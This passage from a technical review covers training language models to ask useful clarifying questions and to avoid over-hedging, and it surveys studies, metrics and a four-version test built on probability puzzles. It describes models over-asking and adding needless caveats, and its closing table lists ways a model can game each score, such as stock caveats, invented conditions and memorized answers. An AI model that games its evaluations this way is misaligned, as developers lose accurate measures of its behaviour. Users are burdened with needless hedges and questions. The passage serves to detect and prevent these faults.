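| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 38.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.3% | 54.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 57.4% | 3.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at getting the missing fact but solved fewer than half the problems. In one problem that required Bayes' rule, a model asked for the missing prior probability, received it and still miscalculated, so a better question wouldn't have helped. Adding four examples of good requests to the prompt didn't help much, and five of the six models then solved fewer problems, some slightly and others substantially. Al Bateh and Saab suspect that models copied the examples instead of looking for the fact missing from their own problem.

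These failures can mislead a developer who rewards only the final answer. A model that asks a good question and then miscalculates gets no reward for asking it. CIGAsk's gain partly avoids this because it depends on how the reply affects the frozen model, not on the trained model's arithmetic. But if the frozen model can't use the reply either, a good question will still get little reward.

### When users will answer only a few questions

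People have limited patience for questions, so a model also has to ask about the most important things first. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to do this for image requests. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and turned the rest into an ordinary request. The model could ask one question for each missing detail before writing a full description. Its reward was the share of missing details that the description recovered.

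Training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2% on new images when the simulated user answered every question. Without questions, the original model recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, so the improvement came from asking questions rather than from better guesses.

The models didn't learn when to stop asking questions, because in training they had to use all their questions unless the user gave up first. When the researchers let them stop early or ask up to twice as many questions, the models asked fewer and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less of the details. Training with simulated users who might stop answering gave no clear advantage with other impatient users. The model trained that way recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the model trained with patient users.

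*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) separately teaches models when to stop asking questions. It uses pairs of medical conversations that are identical except for the last question and answer. The conversation whose last answer makes a correct diagnosis much more likely is labeled "stop," and the one that ends with something less useful is labeled "continue." Each label comes with a written explanation. Because the two conversations are about equally long, a model can't learn simply to stop after a certain number of questions. For the two-child problem, the "stop" conversation could end with "I asked him whether he had any boys" and the "continue" conversation with "His son is seven."

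Pranav M R and colleagues also tested their model in 456 rounds with 76 people, who tried to recreate a picture and could stop answering questions at any time. They answered an average of 2.81 questions with the trained model and 4.90 with the original, and finished in 440 seconds rather than 534. Their final images also moved about twice as far toward the target with the trained model, although the improvement was small with both models.

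The trained model asked fewer questions, but the total number of words per round rose from 195 to 267 because its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer. Some of the training gain may therefore come from fitting more into each question. A developer who limits the number of questions may also want to limit their length.

### Asking how someone learned about the boy

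For the two-child problem, "Can you give more context?" is a poor question because the user can't tell which context matters. They may reply with Mr. Smith's age or repeat that one child is a boy. A better question is "Did you ask about boys, or did the parent mention one?" because it offers two possibilities that the user can recognize without knowing probability theory.

Even this question may not settle the answer. If the user asked whether Mr. Smith has at least one boy, the answer is 1/3. If Mr. Smith mentioned a boy himself, the answer could be 1/3, 1/2 or 1, depending on how he decided what to say.

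A model that receives the reply "He mentioned his son" should ask another question before answering 1/2, or state its assumption that he was equally likely to mention either child. Training puzzles that lack only one sentence could encourage models to skip this step, because a single reply always completes them. The training set should include some puzzles that need a follow-up question and some that need none.

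The user also has to be able to answer the follow-up question. An answer to "What is the probability that a father of a boy and a girl would mention the boy?" would provide exactly the missing quantity, but hardly anyone could give one. "Was he talking about his children in general, or was there a reason he mentioned a son?" is less precise but more likely to get a useful reply. For instance, if Mr. Smith mentioned a boy because he was looking for a boys' soccer team, the situation is closer to him answering whether he has a son than to him choosing one of his children at random to mention.

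### Users who don't know the answer

Sometimes the user can't supply the missing fact, perhaps because they read the puzzle in a book or heard about Mr. Smith from someone else. The training methods described here rarely prepare a model for this. CIGAsk's simulated user knew what it had meant to ask, the scripted shoppers knew which jacket they wanted, and the people recreating pictures could look at the target.

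CIGAsk's rewards would even penalize a sensible reply in this situation. If the training data label the two-child question as ambiguous, a model that gives both answers without asking loses 0.3. A model that asks gets the 0.3 bonus even if the user replies "I don't know."

A developer could include some simulated users who don't know how the information arose, though none of these studies has tested this. The correct final reply to those users would be a conditional answer, and a model would lose points for rephrasing a question it had already asked. Other simulated users could give partial replies, such as "I think he brought it up himself."

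Some evidence suggests that models can use partial replies. Huang and colleagues had models play Twenty Questions with a partner that could pass when neither "yes" nor "no" fitted. Several of the stronger models did well even though the partner passed on many of their questions, because they kept narrowing the possibilities. Similarly, the reply "He brought it up himself" doesn't settle the two-child question, but it rules out the version in which he was answering a yes-or-no question.

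When the cases are this short, the model can give the answers and ask the question in one reply: "It's 1/3 if you asked whether he has a boy, and 1/2 if he picked one of his children at random to tell you about. Do you know which it was?"

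## Measuring and preventing over-hedging

A model that has learned to look for missing facts, ask questions and check presuppositions may start doing so when nothing is wrong. Over-hedging means adding caveats, cases or clarifying questions that would not change the answer or the user's decision. To measure it, a developer first has to separate vague hedges from useful statements. As an illustration, here is one of each in reply to the two-child question:

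| Kind of reply | Sample |
|---|---|
| Vague hedge | "It depends on how you look at it, but it's probably about 1/3." |
| Useful statement | "1/3 if someone asked Mr. Smith whether he has a boy, but 1/2 if you heard about one of his children picked at random." |

A useful caveat names a condition that the user can check and says how the answer changes, while a vague hedge does neither. A quick way to tell them apart is to see whether the caveat would fit a different question equally well. "It depends on how you look at it" would fit just as well in a reply about Mr. Jones, whose older child is a girl, even though that question needs no caveat. The condition about how someone learned of the boy makes sense only in the question about Mr. Smith.

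Looking for hedging words won't separate useful conditions from empty ones. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, has a model judge rate hedging from 1 to 5 and lists "this assumes" as an example of a caveat, so an explicit assumption would count as hedging. The rubric in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) gives credit for "it depends", because softer claims can make the other person less inclined to argue. Each rubric suits its own study, but a developer who used one to train a model to surface hidden assumptions could discourage useful conditions or encourage empty ones. Sadi and colleagues found that hedging words are also a poor sign of error.

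### Preference labels that favor hedges

Training can reward vague hedges without anyone intending it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) examined VLFeedback, a set of preference pairs for models that answer questions about images. Ratings by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, determined which reply in each pair was preferred. In pairs whose replies differed in length by at most 15%, the preferred replies contained 2,664 hedges such as "appears to be", 1.48 times as many as the 1,794 in the rejected replies.

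That ratio alone doesn't prove that GPT-4V favored hedged replies. Careful descriptions may contain more hedges because "appears to be" is the right phrase for a blurry object. The researchers therefore edited 96 replies using fixed rules that left the claims about the image unchanged. The rules changed "there is" to "there appears to be" and added a stock opening and a sentence of filler to each reply. Three newer judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, gave the edited replies higher scores, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on average. Because the experiment tested all the edits together, it can't show how much of the increase came from the hedges.

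The model they trained on judge-labeled pairs learned to hedge more, producing 2.3 times as many hedges as before across three tests. In one of them, the share of replies with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55%. These are total counts, so longer replies could explain part of the increase. When Liang and colleagues labeled pairs without a judge, by how well the image supported each reply, the preferred replies had only 1.02 times as many hedges as the rejected ones.

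Judges can also have the opposite bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that all the judges it tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for expressing uncertainty. The models and tasks differ, so a developer can't assume that a judge is biased in either direction.

An easy way to check whether a judge rewards over-hedging is to have it compare three versions of a correct reply: one plain, one with a vague hedge, and one that names the condition the answer depends on and gives both answers. The judge should never prefer the vague hedge. It should prefer the version with the condition when the question leaves out a process that determines the answer, and the plain version when the question is complete.

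The preference pairs need a similar check before training. A developer can count hedges in the preferred and rejected replies, but should count them separately for complete and incomplete questions. The preferred reply to an incomplete question should contain more conditions than the rejected one. If the preferred replies to complete questions contain far more hedges than the rejected ones, training is likely to teach needless caveats.

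### How stable judges are when they grade hedging

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested whether nine models gave consistent verdicts. In one task, the models graded how much replies to political questions hedged, either as a yes-or-no decision or on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers repeated the same request, added random characters that they told the models to ignore, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. On average, these variations changed at most 0.7% of the verdicts on hedging.

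Arguing with the judges had a much larger effect. The table shows the average share of verdicts that changed over as many as ten rounds of pushback. On the five-point scale, a change usually means a move of at least two points, which partly explains the lower figures.

| Pushback | Yes or no | Scale from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 12% | 13% |
| A counterargument | 30% | 11% |
| A claim of expert authority | 39% | 16% |
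| An invented consensus of reviewers | 54% | 32% |
| Arguments adapted by another model | 64% | 72% |

The judges varied widely in how often they kept their verdicts after pushback. Averaged over all kinds of pushback, GPT-5.2 kept 88.5% of its yes-or-no verdicts on hedging, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 12.5%. Sonnet kept 61.5% on the five-point scale, so the choice of scale can matter as much as the choice of judge.

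Most judges used in training give one verdict without being challenged, so the near-perfect consistency on repeated requests is the more relevant result. But it doesn't show that the judge is accurate, because the political replies had no agreed correct grades. A judge that counts every "if" as a hedge could make the same mistake every time. A developer still needs people to label a sample that includes both vague hedges and useful conditions.

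Disagreement among several judges can show which replies deserve a closer look. Verdicts changed less often under pressure when more of the nine judges had agreed at the start. For yes-or-no grades of hedging, the correlation between initial agreement and how often verdicts changed was moderate, between −0.39 and −0.46.

### Checks for needless questions

Clarifying questions can be needless too. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details from long tasks for AI agents, such as which file to use, and let the agents question a simulated user. A model judge then looked for three signs of over-asking:

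- **Repeated questions.** The agent asks the same thing again, or asks for something the user has already supplied.
- **Unnecessary questions.** The answer is already in the request.
- **Costly questions.** The agent asks at least three questions and gains little from them, which the researchers define as a cost-efficiency below 0.3.

The judge also flagged agents that asked too little. The figures cover only trials in which the agent asked something.

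| Model | Asked too much | Asked too little |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% | 31% |

The models least likely to ask too many questions were also the most likely to ask too few, so a low rate of over-asking isn't a good result by itself. The second column also leaves out agents that never asked, such as Gemini 3 Flash in one set of programming tasks.

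Asking more questions didn't always bring more success. On one set of 100 tasks, being allowed to ask questions raised the success rates of both GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points. But GPT-5.2 asked more questions, so it gained only 0.07 points per question, compared with 0.17 for Sonnet. The instructions warned agents that information might be missing, which probably encouraged them to ask.

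Pu and colleagues also kept some tasks that agents reliably completed without the missing detail. These "benign" tasks are useful controls because a detail is missing but doesn't matter. Sonnet 4.5 adjusted to both the task and the user. It asked 0.99 questions per trial when the detail was critical and the user was waiting to help, but 0.22 when the detail was benign and the user was a busy executive.

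Even a single question can be a burden if its answer was easy to find. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, score the cost of each question as

cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10),

where r is how easy the question is to read, from 0 to 20, and v is how valuable its answer is likely to be, from 0 to 10. As an illustration, "Did someone ask Mr. Smith whether he has a boy?" might get r = 18 and v = 9, for a cost of 1.2. "Can you give more context?" might get r = 14 and v = 3, for a cost of 2.

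Two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the higher-cost conversation more tiring 75% of the time. The number of words in the questions predicted their choice only 57% of the time, little better than chance. The annotators only read simulated conversations, so people who have to answer the questions may react differently.

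A hard limit on questions reduced the cost far more than telling the model to ask sparingly, which reduced it by only 16%. In customer-service tasks, a limit of three questions reduced the cost by 36%, and the agents kept 80% of the benefit of asking. A limit of one reduced it by 73%, but they kept only 49% of the benefit. Some models need a limit less than others. In one set of telecom tasks without limits, GPT-6 Astra asked an average of 1.6 questions and improved its score by 31.9 points, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and improved by 5.5 points.

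### How users react to questions and caveats

People can like clarifying questions and still be worse off in one respect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. For half of them, the assistant asked two relevant questions before answering. Two of every three answers broke one of the user's stated requirements.

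| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more likely to miss errors in the parts of the decision those questions covered. They accepted 60% of answers with an error there and 43% of answers with an error elsewhere. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that the user could install without help, as they wanted, but that would arrive after the deadline. The answers also followed the preferences people had just given, so the study can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a more personal answer.

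A user who has answered a model's question about a hidden assumption, such as how they learned about Mr. Smith's son, may feel that the hard part is over and not check the model's final answer. A test should therefore grade that answer as well as the question.

Zheng and colleagues chose their questions for relevance, and participants rated them about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, so the results don't show how people react to unnecessary questions. The evidence on caveats is also indirect. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people rated advice that came with different kinds of AI disclaimer. Their trust averaged 3.94 out of 5, and they generally found the advice credible regardless of the disclaimer, so a general warning may do little to make people check an answer.

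*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that explaining refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare, but made no clear difference when they were frequent. The study didn't test caveats, but if they work the same way, a model that attaches one to every answer would weaken the few that matter.

### A test with four versions of each question

A developer can build an acceptance test from four versions of each question, which differ in whether the process is stated, whether it matters, and whether the question assumes something false. For example, a college has two classes, and every student takes exactly one. A researcher asks "How many students are in your class?", everyone she asks answers correctly, and the model has to work out the average answer.

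| Version | What the question says | Good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Process stated | The classes have 10 and 90 students. She asks every student. | 82 |
| Process missing and decisive | The classes have 10 and 90 students. It doesn't say whom she asks. | 82 if she asked every student, 50 if she asked the two teachers |
| Process missing but irrelevant | Both classes have 50 students. It doesn't say whom she asks. | 50 |
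| False presupposition | The classes have 10 and 90 students. She asks the teachers of "all three classes". | There are only two classes. Their teachers' answers average 50. |

The 82 is the average answer when ten students say 10 and ninety say 90: (10 × 10 + 90 × 90)/100. In half of the test items, the version with a stated process should have her ask the teachers, so that a model can't succeed by always choosing the larger number.

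The version with two equal classes is the most revealing control. It omits the same fact as the version where that fact changes the answer, so a model that reacts to the omission without working out its effect will add a needless caveat. The answer "50, whoever she asked" isn't a false alarm, because it tells the user that the missing fact makes no difference.

Five scores show different things and are best kept apart:

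- **Detection** is the share of decisive versions in which the reply identifies the missing fact. "It depends on the survey" doesn't count, but asking "Did she ask students or teachers?" does.
- **False alarms** are caveats, extra cases or questions that suggest a complete answer could change. The developer should report the rate separately for stated and irrelevant processes.
- **Correctness** covers every number, matched to its own case. A reply that gives 50 for students and 82 for teachers has detected the gap but got both cases wrong. For the false presupposition, the reply has to correct the number of classes.
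- **Coverage** works as before, with a reference list of processes.
- **Length** is the number of words beyond the shortest adequate reply. Comparing it only among correct replies avoids rewarding a short wrong answer.

Averaging scores across the four versions of an item could hide serious faults. A model that always gives a plain number can pass the stated and irrelevant versions and fail the other two. A model that finds every problem but also adds a caveat to every complete question would pass only those other two. Both would score 50%. If an item counts as passed only when the model handles all four versions correctly, both score zero. This standard is strict because a model that is right 90% of the time on each version, with independent errors, would pass only about 66% of items.

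The question with a false presupposition also needs matched questions whose presuppositions are true, because models that correct more false presuppositions often reject more true ones. The version with a stated process can be one of these matches, since it correctly assumes there are two classes. Other items should require outside knowledge, because the number of classes is unusually easy to check.

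### How many warnings would be useful

As with false presuppositions, needless warnings can outnumber useful ones when most questions are sound. Suppose 5% of 1,000 questions have a decisive hidden assumption. A model that detects 90% of them and raises false alarms on 10% of the rest gives 45 useful warnings (90% of 50) and 95 needless ones (10% of 950). Only 45 of its 140 warnings, or 32%, are useful.

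Detecting more hidden assumptions would hardly help. Even if the model found all 50, only 34% of its warnings would be useful. For four in five to be useful, a model that gives 45 useful warnings could give at most about 11 needless ones, which is a false-alarm rate of about 1.2% on the 950 questions without hidden assumptions.

In general, if a share b of questions have a decisive hidden assumption, the model detects a share d of them, and a share u of the warnings should be useful, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is

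f = b × d × (1 − u) / ((1 − b) × u).

The table keeps detection at 90%.

| Questions with a decisive hidden assumption | Useful warnings with 10% false alarms | Highest false-alarm rate for four in five to be useful |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 32% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 69% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 90% | 22.5% |

The last row shows how misleading a test with equal numbers of complete and incomplete questions can be. If only 5% of questions were incomplete, most of the warnings from a model that looks excellent on that test would be needless. The 5% is only an example, and the 13% found in WildChat conversations is the rate of false presuppositions, not incomplete questions. A developer would have to label a sample of their own users' questions to estimate the actual rate.

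A small test can't confirm a false-alarm rate as low as 1.2%. If a model raises no false alarms on 100 control questions, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.2% would take about 250 different controls with no false alarms. Rewording one puzzle 250 times wouldn't work, since a model that understands it once will probably understand it every time.

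The four-in-five figure is also a choice. A needless clarifying question inconveniences the user more than a needless clause stating an assumption, so a developer could reasonably accept more false alarms from stated assumptions and count the two kinds separately.

### How a model can game each score

The table lists a shortcut for each score and a way to block it. These remedies are proposals, except for pairing question value with recall.

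| Score | Shortcut | What it looks like in transcripts | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Attach a stock caveat to everything | "This may depend on how the data were collected" appears in replies about cards, classes and tanks | Give credit only for naming the missing fact and its effect; add questions where the missing process is irrelevant |
| False alarms | Never warn | Confident single numbers, even when the reasoning mentions a gap | Reward the decisive and irrelevant versions together, with no credit unless both are right |
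| Correctness | Memorize the usual answer | The reply gives 82 even when the researcher asked the teachers | Vary the numbers and the stated process |
| Coverage | List every process imaginable | Repeated cases under new names, or respondents who lied although the question rules it out | Count precision too, and match each process only once |
| Length | Drop the conditions | "50 or 82", with no explanation of which applies | Reward brevity only among replies that name each condition |
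| False presuppositions | Object to some detail in every question | "Actually, there may be more than two classes" | Add questions with true presuppositions on the same subjects |
| Value of questions | Ask one safe question and stop | A good question about one missing fact, then guesses about the others | Also score recall, the share of missing facts that the model obtains |

Question value has this weakness because a judge can grade only the questions the model asks. In a shopping task where users held back about seven requirements each, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues found that agents learned only 31% of the requirements, even with no limit on questions. An agent that reviewed each question before asking it asked more valuable questions on average, but learned slightly fewer requirements because it mistook options on product pages for the shopper's preferences. When the agent had to give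 a grounded reason before dropping a question, it recovered about half of the loss, and its task score rose by 5.2 points in tests with three models. The same rule didn't help in another retail task.

Changing the reward can also replace one kind of over-hedging with another. If the judge penalizes the words "it depends", the model may write "subject to the usual caveats" instead. If the judge requires a condition, the model may invent one, such as "82, assuming standard arithmetic". A developer should therefore read a random sample of the replies that passed, as well as the failures, and check what the user would lose if each caveat were deleted. If the user would lose neither a fact to check nor a different answer, the reply should have failed. The developer can then train the model on preference pairs in which that reply is rejected and the same answer without the caveat is preferred.
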